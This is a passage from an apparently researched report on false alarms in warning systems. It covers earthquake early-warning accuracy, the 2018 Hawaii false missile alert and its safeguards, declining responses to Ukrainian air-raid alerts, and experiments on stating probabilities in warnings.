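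Japan's national system works this way, and so does ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for the West Coast. Mexico's system, in operation since 1991, is simpler and announces only that it has detected an earthquake people are likely to feel. Google's system uses phones instead of seismometers. The sensor a phone uses to rotate its screen can also detect a P wave, and a server checks whether many phones in one area report shaking at the same time (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). By the end of 2023, Google's system covered 98 countries.

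Unlike tornado warnings, these alerts go out without a forecaster's approval, because there isn't time for anyone to check them.

### Why waiting costs warning time

A large earthquake begins as a small break that keeps spreading along the fault. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, argue that software can measure how far the break has spread but can't predict how far it will go. During the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, the Japanese system's magnitude estimate kept rising as the fault continued to break. Crowell and colleagues had reported that the first three to five seconds reveal the size of very large earthquakes. However, *Seismogeodetic P‐wave Amplitude*, which used more data but from a single region, found that earthquakes above magnitude 7.5 still looked alike that early.

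This makes it very hard to give early warning of strong shaking. Suppose someone 65 kilometres from the source wants an alert only for shaking above 10% of g, the acceleration due to gravity. It would take an earthquake of about magnitude 8 to shake them that hard, and the software would need about 18 seconds to recognise one. The S wave covers 65 kilometres in about 18.6 seconds, so the alert would arrive almost together with the shaking.

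Minson and colleagues also simulated a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the coast of northern California and breaks the San Andreas fault southwards, towards San Francisco. This is close to the best case for early warning, because the rupture starts far from the city. They assumed that the warning system added no delay.

| Shaking that triggers San Francisco's alert | Time of alert after the earthquake begins | Magnitude by then | Warning before that level of shaking |
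|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of g (light) | 20 seconds | 7.0 | 48 seconds |
| 5% of g (moderate) | 38 seconds | 7.4 | 33 seconds |
| 10% of g (strong) | 54 seconds | 7.6 | 19 seconds |
| 20% of g (very strong) | 67 seconds | 7.7 | 8 seconds |

Very strong shaking reaches San Francisco about 75 seconds after the earthquake begins. Residents who accept an alert for light shaking have about 55 seconds to prepare before the very strong shaking arrives, while residents who wait for certainty have 8. But most earthquakes that look like this one after 20 seconds stop growing before they can do the city much harm, so most of the early alerts would be false alarms for anyone concerned only with very strong shaking.

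A higher alert threshold causes more missed earthquakes, as it does for tornadoes, and also shortens the warning time when an alert is still sent. In real systems, detection and delivery shorten it further. In three earthquakes that Stogaitis describes, Google sent its first alert between 8 and 18 seconds after the earthquake began.

### Even perfect knowledge leaves false alarms

An alert system would still make mistakes even if it received an earthquake's final magnitude immediately, because earthquakes of the same magnitude and distance can shake a place very differently. About a third of the time, the actual shaking is less than half or more than double the median estimate.

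Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, used simulations to find out how much this matters. They generated 480,000 years of Californian earthquakes, about 40 million in all, and another 10 million earthquakes at random locations. For each earthquake, they calculated the shaking that a system with perfect information would predict at a user's location, then drew the "actual" shaking at random from the spread around that prediction. They counted an alert as a false alarm if the shaking that followed was too weak to harm the user.

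To catch most harmful shaking, an earthquake alert system has to send alerts even when harm is unlikely. If shaking becomes harmful at 20% of g, a system that sends alerts only when the expected shaking reaches that level catches only 28% of harmful earthquakes. This is because small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and a few of them shake a place much harder than expected. Those few still outnumber the large earthquakes for which the system correctly forecasts harmful shaking.

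Whether that is worthwhile depends on r, the harm that a user can prevent by acting divided by the cost of acting. In terms of the measures defined earlier, the formula that Minson and colleagues use becomes:

share of preventable loss saved = probability of detection × [1 − 1 / (r × (1 − false alarm ratio))]

The formula's last fraction is the cost of responding. If 70% of alerts are false, a user must act 3.3 times for each harmful earthquake the system detects. The table applies the formula to their results for shaking of 20% of g, at three values of r. The detection figure in the last row follows from the 80% saving they report.

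| Alert when the chance of harmful shaking is at least | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio | Loss saved, r = 100 | Loss saved, r = 5 | Loss saved, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

Someone who can avoid a falling bookcase by spending a few seconds under a table has a very high r, the ratio of the loss avoided to the loss from acting. That person does best with the lowest threshold, even though four alerts in five are false. A printer who loses $200 by stopping the presses and $1,000 if they jam has an r of 5 and does best with a threshold of about 10%. When r is 2, the low thresholds cost more than they save.

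An emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor costs more than $250 million, not counting the damage to the reactor's working life. With a false alarm ratio of 70%, the operator would pay for 3.3 shutdowns per harmful earthquake, so the shutdowns would be worthwhile only if they prevented more than about $830 million of damage each time a harmful earthquake struck. Minson and colleagues doubt that early warning suits nuclear plants. Slowing a train is much cheaper, because the train can speed up again if no shaking comes. Automatic brakes work just as well after ten false alarms as after none, so for automated systems the only drawback of a false alarm is the cost of acting on it.

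The number of false alarms may also matter to people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* (2019), Minson and colleagues calculated that a typical place in California feels at least light shaking about twice a decade. A system very likely to detect both earthquakes would probably also send four false alarms.

That is a false alarm ratio of about 67%, not far below the 74% for American tornado warnings, but it amounts to only one false alarm every two and a half years. The average county in the southeastern tornado surveys had about two a year. The estimate leaves out false alarms caused by faulty sensors and software, because the simulation includes no alerts triggered by noise.

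### What people say they would accept

Bostrom, McBride and colleagues (2022), in *Great expectations for earthquake early warnings on the United States West Coast*, surveyed 3,276 adults online in February 2021 (1,219 in California, 1,020 in Oregon and 1,037 in Washington). Majorities in all three states said they would still want alerts if the system sometimes sent false ones, although about a quarter of respondents didn't know. About 24% expected to be annoyed by a false alert, compared with 32% by a missed one.

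Most of these respondents were guessing about a system they had never used. Only 25% of Californians and about 11% of people in Oregon and Washington had heard of ShakeAlert, and phone alerts had not yet started in the latter two states. The answers were also somewhat inconsistent. More people expected to be annoyed by a missed earthquake than by a false alert, yet more said they would still want the system if it missed earthquakes than if it sent false alerts.

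Los Angeles had already had a real test of how people react when no alert comes. In July 2019, two large earthquakes struck near Ridgecrest, well outside the county. The city's ShakeAlertLA app, which had more than 500,000 downloads, sent no alert for either because the shaking expected in Los Angeles was below its threshold. These were correct silences in the report's terms, but many users were furious. According to *L.A.'s ShakeAlert earthquake warning app worked exactly as planned* (Baumgaertner, 2019), officials agreed within weeks to lower the threshold from light to weak shaking. Angry users are not a representative sample, but they were reacting to something that had happened to them.

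A technician working on Mexico City's 12,000 public sirens set them off by mistake on 6 September 2017. The next night they sounded for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake, about two minutes before the shaking arrived. On 19 September they sounded for a planned drill and then, about two hours later, for the magnitude 7.1 Puebla earthquake, which badly damaged the city. On 23 September they sounded for an aftershock that most residents didn't feel.

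*Lessons from Mexico's earthquake early warning system* (Allen, Cochran and colleagues, *Eos*, 2018) describes interviews that a team of seismologists and social scientists held in Mexico City in early October 2017. The people interviewed were generally positive about the system, and were much more willing to accept an alert with no shaking, or even no earthquake, than to go without a timely warning. One company's chief financial officer thought that losing half an hour's work every two months to a drill or false alert would be acceptable.

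These conversations took place two weeks after a disaster and were not a representative survey. Allen and colleagues warn that support may fade as more time passes since the last damaging earthquake.

People in Japan also seem to tolerate false alerts. The country's system sent a false alert for a magnitude 9 earthquake in 2016, and in 2018 it mistook two minor earthquakes for one larger one. Baumgaertner reports that 90% of people surveyed approved of the system, and that more than three quarters of the public understood that false alarms were possible. The article doesn't give sample sizes or date the surveys, so they may predate these false alerts.

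Bostrom and colleagues cite other Japanese surveys from after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. The alert system had misestimated the earthquake's size and location, then performed poorly during the aftershocks. Most respondents still found the system useful, and in one survey only 5% wanted no alerts.

Google's data cover far more people, but a less representative group. Stogaitis reports that more than 1.5 million users answered a short survey attached to their alerts. Of those who had felt no shaking, 79% still called the alert "very helpful". But Google had sent 790 million alerts, more than 500 for every response, and people who found an alert pointless may well have skipped the survey.

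### What people do

Someone can approve of a warning system and still ignore its warnings. Bostrom and colleagues asked people what they had done in the last earthquake they felt. Only 13% of those who had felt strong or violent shaking said they had dropped, taken cover and held on, as official American advice recommends. Among those who had felt weaker shaking, 7% had done so, and 53% had stopped what they were doing and stayed put.

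These people were mostly responding to shaking rather than to an alert, so the figures don't measure compliance with alerts. They do suggest that many people haven't learned the advice or don't follow it, and false alarms can't explain that. Almost half also said they would need more than 30 seconds' warning to respond. Even in the favourable San Andreas simulation, an alert that waited for strong shaking would give San Francisco only 19 seconds.

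In Google's survey, the most common response to the company's louder alert for stronger shaking was to drop, cover and hold on, but respondents chose to take part and reported their own behaviour. An interview published by Harvard's earth science department (Harvard EPS, 2026) mentions videos of people in Venezuela looking at their phones and rushing outside before the worst shaking of two earthquakes in June 2026. The videos show that some people responded, but not how many ignored the alert.

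The best evidence that false alarms don't stop people from acting comes from Mexico City. In July 2014 a private app, SkyAlert, sent a false alert to more than a million subscribers, and thousands of people ran into the street. Reddy, who describes the event in *Crying 'Crying Wolf'* (2019), was meeting with the engineers who run the public system when it happened. They dropped their agenda and turned to limiting the damage, because they feared that people would ignore the next real alert.

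Years later the same organisation set off the public alarm by mistake while preparing for a drill. According to Mexico News Daily's *Earthquake alarm goes off in Mexico City by accident*, residents again rushed out of buildings. Some people clearly still took the alarm seriously, but without a count of those who stayed inside, a moderate cry-wolf effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

The Puebla earthquake came only 13 days after the false alarm, but it is a poor test of whether people still trusted the siren. The P wave was strong enough to feel and arrived about five seconds before the alert sounded, so people were already reacting to the shaking. The alert on 7 September would have been a much better test because it came one day after the false alarm and two minutes before any shaking, but Allen and colleagues don't report how many people responded.

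### The false alerts of 2025

On 14 February 2025, Google sent phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro two alerts for an earthquake 55 kilometres off the coastal town of Ubatuba. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that no seismic network had recorded one. In a statement quoted by ITC.ua (2025), Google said its system had detected signals from phones near the coast. It apologised and switched off its alerts throughout Brazil while it investigated.

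Phones can shake for many reasons besides earthquakes, and because large earthquakes are rare in Brazil, a larger share of alerts there tends to be false. Switching the system off removed the risk of another false alarm, but it also meant Google would miss any real earthquake.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles from the supposed source, received instructions to drop, cover and hold on. A USGS geophysicist told Reuters that the system had overestimated earthquakes before but, to his knowledge, had never sent a false alert like this one.

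USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the false alert to five seismometers. Three sent false readings because of a fault in the communications link from Reno, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. Requiring several stations to detect shaking is a good safeguard only if the stations fail independently, and three of these shared a link. USGS is changing how its software recognises false signals while trying to keep alerts as fast as before.

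USGS removed the earthquake from its website within moments, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025), but took 40 days to publish this explanation. More than 40% of people in the West Coast survey had said they would want to know immediately what had happened.

Members of Congress wrote to USGS within a week. In their letter, published by Kevin Mullin's office (2025), they called the public's confusion understandable and asked how the agency decides when to send alerts. USGS has so far explained the technical fault but not how people responded, so its explanation does not show whether the Nevada alert had a cry-wolf effect.

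In Google's worst known failure, its system warned people too little. Android Authority's *Google admits Android's earthquake alerts failed ahead of deadly quake* (2025) reports that in the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, the system sent 500,000 people a low-level notice when it should have sent 10 million people the louder alert. An operator that considers only the false alert in Brazil might raise its alert threshold and make inadequate warnings more likely.

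### Which features explain the tolerance?

The definition of a false alarm probably matters most. Minson and colleagues count an alert as false if the shaking falls short of the user's threshold. The Mexico City residents whom Allen and colleagues interviewed seemed to call an alert false only if there had been no earthquake at all. By September 2017 the public system had issued just over 100 alerts in 26 years, and only one was a technical error with no earthquake. Even including the technician's mistake, the false alarm ratio by the residents' definition was about 2%. Much of the apparent tolerance of false alarms may therefore be satisfaction with a system that seems to residents to be nearly always right.

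Feeling a slight tremor presumably strengthens this impression, because it confirms that the alert had a cause. People who receive tornado warnings rarely get this kind of confirmation. But feeling the shaking can't be essential, since most of Google's respondents who felt nothing still found their alert very helpful.

People have good reason to accept false alarms when responding takes little time or effort, as with the American advice to drop to the floor. This explains tolerance less well in Mexico, where most people interviewed said they left the building when an alert sounded, which can empty an office for half an hour. They were still at least as tolerant as the Americans. However, Mexico City has a much more recent history of deadly earthquakes, so leaving may seem a small disruption compared with the risk of staying in a building that could collapse.

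Quick feedback could make people more or less tolerant of false earthquake alerts. People usually find out within a minute or two whether shaking is coming, so a false alarm wastes little of their time. But the volunteers in the laboratory experiments also found out quickly whether each alarm was true, which is how they learned to ignore unreliable ones.

Knowing why a false alert happened seems to make people slightly more tolerant of it. In the West Coast survey, 38% of people who had heard of ShakeAlert said they wouldn't care about a false alert, compared with 31% of those who hadn't. But most people would still have wanted alerts, and few knew much about how the system worked.

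The rarity of alerts may matter just as much as any of these reasons. Robert de Groot, who coordinates ShakeAlert for USGS, told Baumgaertner that people might stop reacting if they received 30 alerts a day. The West Coast has had few alerts of any kind, and about 62% of people surveyed there thought alerts for weak or mild shaking would be useful. People in New Zealand and Japan, where damaging earthquakes have been much more frequent recently, prefer alerts only for stronger shaking. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Americans may come to share that preference as the novelty of alerts wears off.

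## What did the 2018 Hawaii false missile alert do, and how do repeated missile alerts compare?

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and a second message withdrew it 38 minutes later. The alert left some people anxious for days, and a survey that December found far less confidence in the state's emergency managers than in 2010. It is less clear whether anyone took a later warning less seriously, because researchers measured fear, opinions and intentions. Ukraine provides better evidence of how people act after many missile alerts. The response there had weakened by late summer 2022, though apparently not because the alerts were false.

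### How a drill became an alert

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had been practising for a missile attack for about a year. Each drill began with a call from a warning officer pretending to be at US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region. The officers on duty then sent a test message to a federal computer gateway, which was not supposed to pass it on to the public. The agency regularly ran these drills without notice to make them more realistic.

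*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the first findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The night shift had completed one drill without trouble. Its supervisor decided to run another, unannounced, at the 8 a.m. shift change, when officers would find it hardest to respond well. The day supervisor heard about the plan but thought the drill was for the officers going off duty, and so was not in place to oversee it.

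At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the three day-shift officers, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real alert and included the sentence "this is not a drill".

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | One officer picks the template for a real missile alert from a menu, clicks "yes" when the software asks for confirmation, and sends the alert to the whole state. |
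| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert has reached the public. |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells Governor David Ige that the alert is false. |
| 8:10 | The director tells Pacific Command that there is no missile, which its staff already know. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission of the alert. |
| 8:13–8:26 | Staff contact county agencies and radio and television stations, while calls from the public jam the agency's phone lines. |
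| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no missile threat. |
| 8:24 | The governor repeats this on Twitter. He later says he could not do so sooner because he did not know his password. |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss how to send a correction. |
| 8:30 | The agency calls FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, and gets through on the second attempt. |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to the alert software and creates the correction. |
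| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction to phones and broadcasters. |

The agency's director knew about the mistake within two minutes, but the agency took another 36 minutes to send a correction to the phones that had received the alert. The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert, but it did not remove the message from anyone's screen or tell people that they were safe. Once somebody at FEMA answered, agreeing on the type of correction took 45 seconds, so federal approval was not the main cause of the delay. The agency spent the last 14 minutes preparing and sending the message.

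Pacific Command emailed its own denial to journalists at 8:23, according to the timeline in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the published record of an April 2018 hearing in Honolulu. For more than 20 minutes after that, anyone who was not following the news or social media could still have believed a missile was coming.

In a written statement, the officer reported deliberately choosing the template for a real alert instead of the test template, after hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". The officer refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, so in January Wiley could not judge whether this was true, although he noted that the officer had remembered the misleading sentence correctly. By April the FCC had accepted the explanation. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019)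 quotes the FCC's final report, which concluded that the officer "believed that the missile threat was real". The other officers had heard the word "exercise" and knew that it was a drill.

### The missing safeguards

One officer could send a missile alert to the whole state without anyone else's approval. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testified for the FCC at the Senate hearing that requiring a second officer to sign off would have prevented the false alert. This is very likely right, since the colleagues in the room had understood the recording correctly.

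The alert software also had serious faults. Officers used the same screen and log-in for tests and real alerts. Both also had the same confirmation prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which did not repeat the alert's text. Other agencies' software commonly keeps tests on a separate screen or marks them with colours and watermarks. These features help to prevent accidental clicks, but they would probably not have stopped an officer who believed that a missile was coming and wanted to send a real alert.

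The agency's drill practices were closer to the cause. Other emergency agencies told investigators that they would not tolerate an unsupervised drill and usually scheduled drills in advance. Hawaii was running an unusual number of unannounced drills. The night supervisor's recording also departed from the agency's script. In its final report, the FCC advised agencies not to use the phrase "this is not a drill" while practising, according to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018). The FCC also recommended limiting which employees could write or change a drill message.

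The agency had no procedure for correcting a false alert because it had not expected to send one. Staff had to work out which type of message to use for a correction, get someone at FEMA to agree, and then write it. The checklist for missile alerts also had no step for notifying the agency's public information officer.

The lack of a prepared correction message explains the 38-minute delay better than jammed phone lines do. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), agency staff had access to priority phone services designed for emergencies, but none reported using them during the 38 minutes. However, the investigators did not find that congestion had stopped staff from reaching FEMA or local authorities about the correction. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards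 would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it.

By the end of January, the agency had required two qualified officers to validate every alert and test, and supervisors to receive advance notice of drills. It had also written a template for corrections and asked its supplier to separate tests from real alerts more clearly. It suspended missile drills and later got a new administrator.

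Pacific Command found that its operations centre could not receive ordinary text messages, so the alert did not reach it directly. The centre now gets the state's alerts by email, and the state agency has joined the classified conference call on which Pacific Command confirms missile launches. The FCC later adopted a rule requiring broadcasters and other companies that carry alerts to report a false one within 24 hours of learning of it, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*.

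Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who chaired the hearing, wanted to go further and make the federal government responsible for missile warnings. He argued that the people who know first should tell the public, and that another mistaken missile alert was likely with states and counties in charge.

### Why a higher threshold would not have helped

The Hawaii alert was caused by human error, one of the three causes of false alarms described at the start of this report. Hawaii cannot detect a launch itself. In a real attack, FEMA would notify the state agency, and Pacific Command would confirm the launch separately. On 13 January there was no evidence of a missile and the military had reported nothing, so requiring it to be more certain before reporting a launch would not have prevented the alert.

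A stricter rule for when to send an alert would not have helped either. The officer apparently thought Pacific Command was calling to announce an attack, which would meet almost any threshold.

Requiring a second signature makes an alert harder to send, as a higher threshold does, but it also adds information from a second listener. Suppose an officer has a 5% chance of mistaking a drill for an attack and a 99% chance of recognising a real attack. If two officers must agree, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a false alert falls to 0.25%, while the chance of recognising a real attack falls only to 98%. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for tornadoes, a single officer cautious enough to reach the same 0.25% would recognise only about 88% of real attacks.

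These numbers are invented, and two officers listening to the same confusing recording would not make independent mistakes. The rule could also delay a real alert if the second officer was out of the room, which matters when a missile is minutes away. Still, it blocks far fewer correct warnings than a higher threshold would.

### What people did and felt

McGinnis described "widespread panic", but University of Delaware researchers who asked residents about the alert found much less panic than they had expected, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers: less panic than expected in Hawaii after alert*. Many people looked for confirmation on social media and elsewhere, and many did not know where a shelter was or whether there was one.

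DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most looked for more information and watched what others were doing instead of seeking shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. About 16% saw and shared a tweet by Tulsi Gabbard, one of Hawaii's members of Congress, calling the alert a mistake. People recruited online are probably more likely than others to check social media in an emergency, so the survey may overstate how many people did.

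Checking was reasonable, as it was for the students in the chemical plant experiment, but it could mislead. Another member of Congress, Colleen Hanabusa, recalled at the hearing that one television station had displayed a banner beginning "PACOM confirms" (PACOM is Pacific Command) and that sirens had sounded at Pearl Harbor. People who looked for a second source could therefore find one that appeared to confirm the attack. The uncertainty about shelter also makes it hard to judge how many people believed the alert, because those who stayed where they were may have doubted it or may have had nowhere better to go.

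Murthy and colleagues, at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analysed tweets from the morning of the alert. After removing retweets and quote tweets from the 127,125 that matched their search terms, they had 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people were mostly trying to understand the alert, passing it on, asking whether it was real, or expressing fear. The new themes afterwards were anger at the agency that sent the alert, complaints about not knowing how to take shelter, and distrust ("How can we trust the emergency alarm now?").

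The analysis shows that some people lost trust but not how many, because Murthy and colleagues identified themes without reporting how common each one was. They also searched by words such as "missile and Hawaii" rather than by location, so some of the anger may have come from people outside Hawaii who never received the alert.

Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people who were likely to live in Hawaii, based on their connections with the Twitter accounts of local organisations. The tweets ran from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it, and they measured anxiety from the kinds of words people used. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert* reports that expressed anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction. That comes to about 9% over 38 minutes. For some people, anxiety stayed high for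 at least two days. The rise was especially persistent among those who had seemed least anxious beforehand, according to The Psychologist.

The correction clearly did not end the fear at once, and some people did not know whether to believe it. But lingering anxiety is not the same as a cry-wolf effect, because a person who is still anxious two days later might ignore the next alert or might run for shelter faster. Breznitz's volunteers tended to be less frightened when he threatened them with a shock a second time, but nobody in Hawaii received a second false missile alert in the 18 days that Jones and Silver studied.

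### Did people stop trusting alerts?

Officials feared a loss of trust from the beginning. In February 2018, only 24 days after the alert, Fowlkes (2018) told Congress on behalf of the FCC in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that "this cry of 'wolf' damaged the credibility of alert messaging", but she offered no data.

The best figures come from the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *State of Hawaii Hurricane Behavioral Survey* (2018). Researchers surveyed 2,488 households by post and telephone in December 2018, partly to learn what the public thought of the agency after the false alert. They repeated several questions from a survey completed in 2010.

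| | 2010 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal of confidence in the authorities' ability to decide when people should evacuate | 58% | 28% |
| Some confidence | 37% | 56% |
| Little or no confidence | 4% | 15% |
| Would evacuate for a hurricane if the authorities recommended it (in 2018, "very likely") | 58% | 48% |

The researchers attribute the fall in confidence largely to the missile alert. They may be right, but the two surveys were eight years apart, and 2018 also brought an unusual number of disasters and near disasters to the islands. Without a survey from late 2017, we can't tell how much of the fall had already happened. Only 18% of the households approached took part, and the head of the agency that had sent the false alert signed the introductory letter. Anger at the agency might have made people more likely to respond, or less.

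Even if the alert caused the whole change, it affected people's intentions less than their confidence. The share with a great deal of confidence fell by half, while the share who said they would evacuate fell by about a sixth. The tornado surveys also suggested a weaker effect on what people do than on what they think of a warning system. In 2018, 45% of households still named the authorities' recommendation as one of the two most important factors in deciding whether to leave.

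About 79% of the households also thought the authorities called for evacuation about as often as they should, and only 18% thought they did so too often. This suggests that people doubted the authorities' competence more than they resented needless warnings. If so, issuing fewer hurricane warnings would do little to restore their confidence.

Distrust may also have been partly limited to missile warnings. DeYoung and colleagues' respondents said they were more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. This might be because Hawaii has experience with tsunamis or because the false alert was about a missile. The survey has no comparison from before the alert to separate these explanations.

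These studies show fear, anger and lower stated confidence, but none followed people through a later real alert. Officials feared that a lasting loss of trust would weaken people's response to genuine warnings, and this evidence does not show whether it did.

### More than 3,000 air-raid alerts in Ukraine

People in Ukraine received missile and air-raid alerts so often that researchers could measure how behaviour changed. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, studied 3,256 alerts between March and September 2022. They used location records from about 17 million mobile devices, roughly 60% of those in the country. For each alert, they compared how far devices moved in each minute from 10 minutes before the alert to 30 minutes after it.

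Movement was steady before the alerts and rose sharply after them, which suggests that people were responding to the alerts rather than to something earlier. The response was strong from March to June and much weaker from July to September. These findings don't depend on what people remembered or were willing to admit, so they are stronger evidence about behaviour than any survey from Hawaii.

Movement is an imperfect measure of sheltering, though, because people can take shelter without going far. Ukrainians learned a "rule of two walls": stay indoors with at least two walls between you and the street. People who switched to this would have moved less while still protecting themselves. Van Dijcke and colleagues therefore looked separately at devices that were at least 100 metres from home throughout the period and at devices that were already travelling. The response fell by almost the same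 amount in both groups. They also checked altitude, which dropped after alerts in the spring, as expected if people were going down to basements. By late summer that drop had almost disappeared, so people had apparently not replaced running with going underground.

The cry-wolf effect was another possible explanation. If people had learned to disbelieve the alerts, the response should have fallen less in places where attacks more often followed them. Van Dijcke and colleagues split the alerts in half by how many local alerts had been false over the previous 3, 7 and 14 days. The decline was similar in both halves.

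This is good evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect, but it does not rule one out. A single alert could cover a whole region, so an alert that counted as correct because of one strike may have seemed false to a family living 50 kilometres away. The same problem arises with counties and tornado warnings.

The researchers favour an explanation they call alert fatigue. They divided the alerts in half again, by how long people in the area had spent under alert during the previous three weeks. In March and April, people responded similarly to both halves. Later the response fell in both, but it fell further where people had spent more time under alert, which fits the definition of warning fatigue. A typical alert lasted an hour, so some of these people had spent a large part of their days and nights under alert.

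Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that fatigue was the main cause of the decline. That seems too strong, since they also describe the difference between the two halves as marginal, and the response fell even where exposure was lower. People may instead have become used to the danger. Someone who has lived through 200 alerts unharmed may believe each one is genuine, feel no more tired than before, and still decide the risk to one person in a large city is small enough to accept.

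Two other results suggest that people still responded when they felt in danger. When the government issued special nationwide warnings, for example around Independence Day in August, responses to local alerts were about 50% larger than usual for the period. Also, people 275 kilometres from the front line responded about half as strongly as people close to it. These results are compatible with fatigue, since exhausted people might also make an extra effort when the danger seems greater, but they fit getting used to danger at least as well.

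### What the weaker response cost

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated how many casualties the alerts had prevented. They measured how strongly movement after an alert was associated with fewer casualties in the early months and applied that relationship to the whole period. They estimated that if nobody had moved after the alerts, there would have been about 1,617 more civilian casualties, equal to 45% of the number recorded. If people had moved as little as they did by late summer, there would have been about 1,269 more, or 35%.

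These percentages compare the casualties prevented with those that occurred, which makes them easy to misread. The recorded total implied by the figures is about 3,600 casualties. Without the alerts, there would have been about 4,900 to 5,200, so the alerts prevented between 26% and 31% of the casualties expected without them.

The researchers estimated that a further 8% to 15% of the recorded casualties, roughly 290 to 540 people, could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did in the spring. This estimate is less certain than the fall in movement, because places where people moved more may have had fewer casualties for other reasons, such as better shelters or less accurate attacks.

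A higher threshold might have helped in Ukraine, unlike in Hawaii, because fewer alerts would have meant less time spent under them. Suppose that it had restored the response to its spring level but missed some attacks. Based on the casualty estimates, casualties would have fallen only if the missed attacks accounted for less than roughly 15% to 30% of the harm that alerts could prevent. The true limit is probably lower, because a higher threshold would be unlikely to restore the response completely. If people had merely become used to the war, it might not restore the response at all.

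### Repeated evacuation messages

A weaker response to repeated messages can have causes other than fatigue. The Living Library's *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response to SMS* summarises a recent study that tracked an evacuation using phone data. The number of phones connected in the warned areas fell by 80% within an hour and a half of the first text messages, and later messages had smaller effects.

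Fatigue is a poor explanation for most of that difference. If four out of five people have already left, a second message can move at most the remaining fifth. Those who remain are also more likely to have trouble leaving or to have already decided to stay. A fall in connections may also be an imperfect measure of evacuation, since phones disconnect when a battery runs out or a mast loses power.

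The study also found that many people left areas that had received no warning, and that people in richer areas left sooner. Warned and unwarned residents behaved more alike in richer areas, so residents there may have relied more on other information. To detect fatigue in an evacuation like this, researchers would need to compare people who were still at home and faced the same danger but had received different numbers of messages.

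## How can a false alarm be made less damaging without raising the threshold?

Raising the threshold for tornado warnings would probably do more harm through missed tornadoes than good through greater trust. Operators of a warning system can instead change the information in an alert, the number of people who receive it, the action it recommends and what people are told afterwards. Experiments best support stating the probability of the event and letting people check an alarm before acting on it. Officials often recommend explaining false alarms afterwards, but hardly anyone has tested whether this helps.

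### Stating the probability

A siren sounds the same whether forecasters think a tornado is 15% or 90% likely. If they publish the probability, people can choose their own thresholds. A family in a mobile home might leave at 10%, while a factory that would lose a day's production by stopping might wait for 50%. People who see a 30% forecast also know that a tornado may not form, so they have less reason to call the forecast a mistake if none does.

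Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared probabilities with plain advice in a 100-round game. In each round, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. The chance of a loss varied between rounds and averaged 50%. In the version most like a warning system, protection cost 75 tokens, so paying was worthwhile only when a loss was more than 75% likely. Thirty students played with each kind of forecast.

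| What students received each round | Paid when paying was best | Took the risk when that was best |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 22% | 77% |
| Plain advice | 62% | 86% |
| The probability of a loss | 88% | 81% |
| Both | 82% | 83% |

Plain advice was best at getting students to stay put, while probabilities were best at getting them to take the unusual step of protecting themselves. Giving students both kept most of each gain. The 62% is surprisingly low, because the advice to pay was rarely wrong. A loss followed the advice to pay about seven times in eight, if the probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper's benchmark figures imply.

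Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to a cry-wolf effect. As wrong forecasts accumulated, students became less likely to take the unusual action, and the effect of each error was over 50% larger when they had only advice. But the wrong forecasts included misses, in which students were advised to take the risk and a loss followed. If the probabilities were evenly distributed and protection cost 75 tokens, 100 rounds would contain about 28 misses and only 3 false alarms. The experiment therefore shows that errors in general weaken responses to plain advice more than responses to probabilities, but it provides much less evidence about false alarms in particular.

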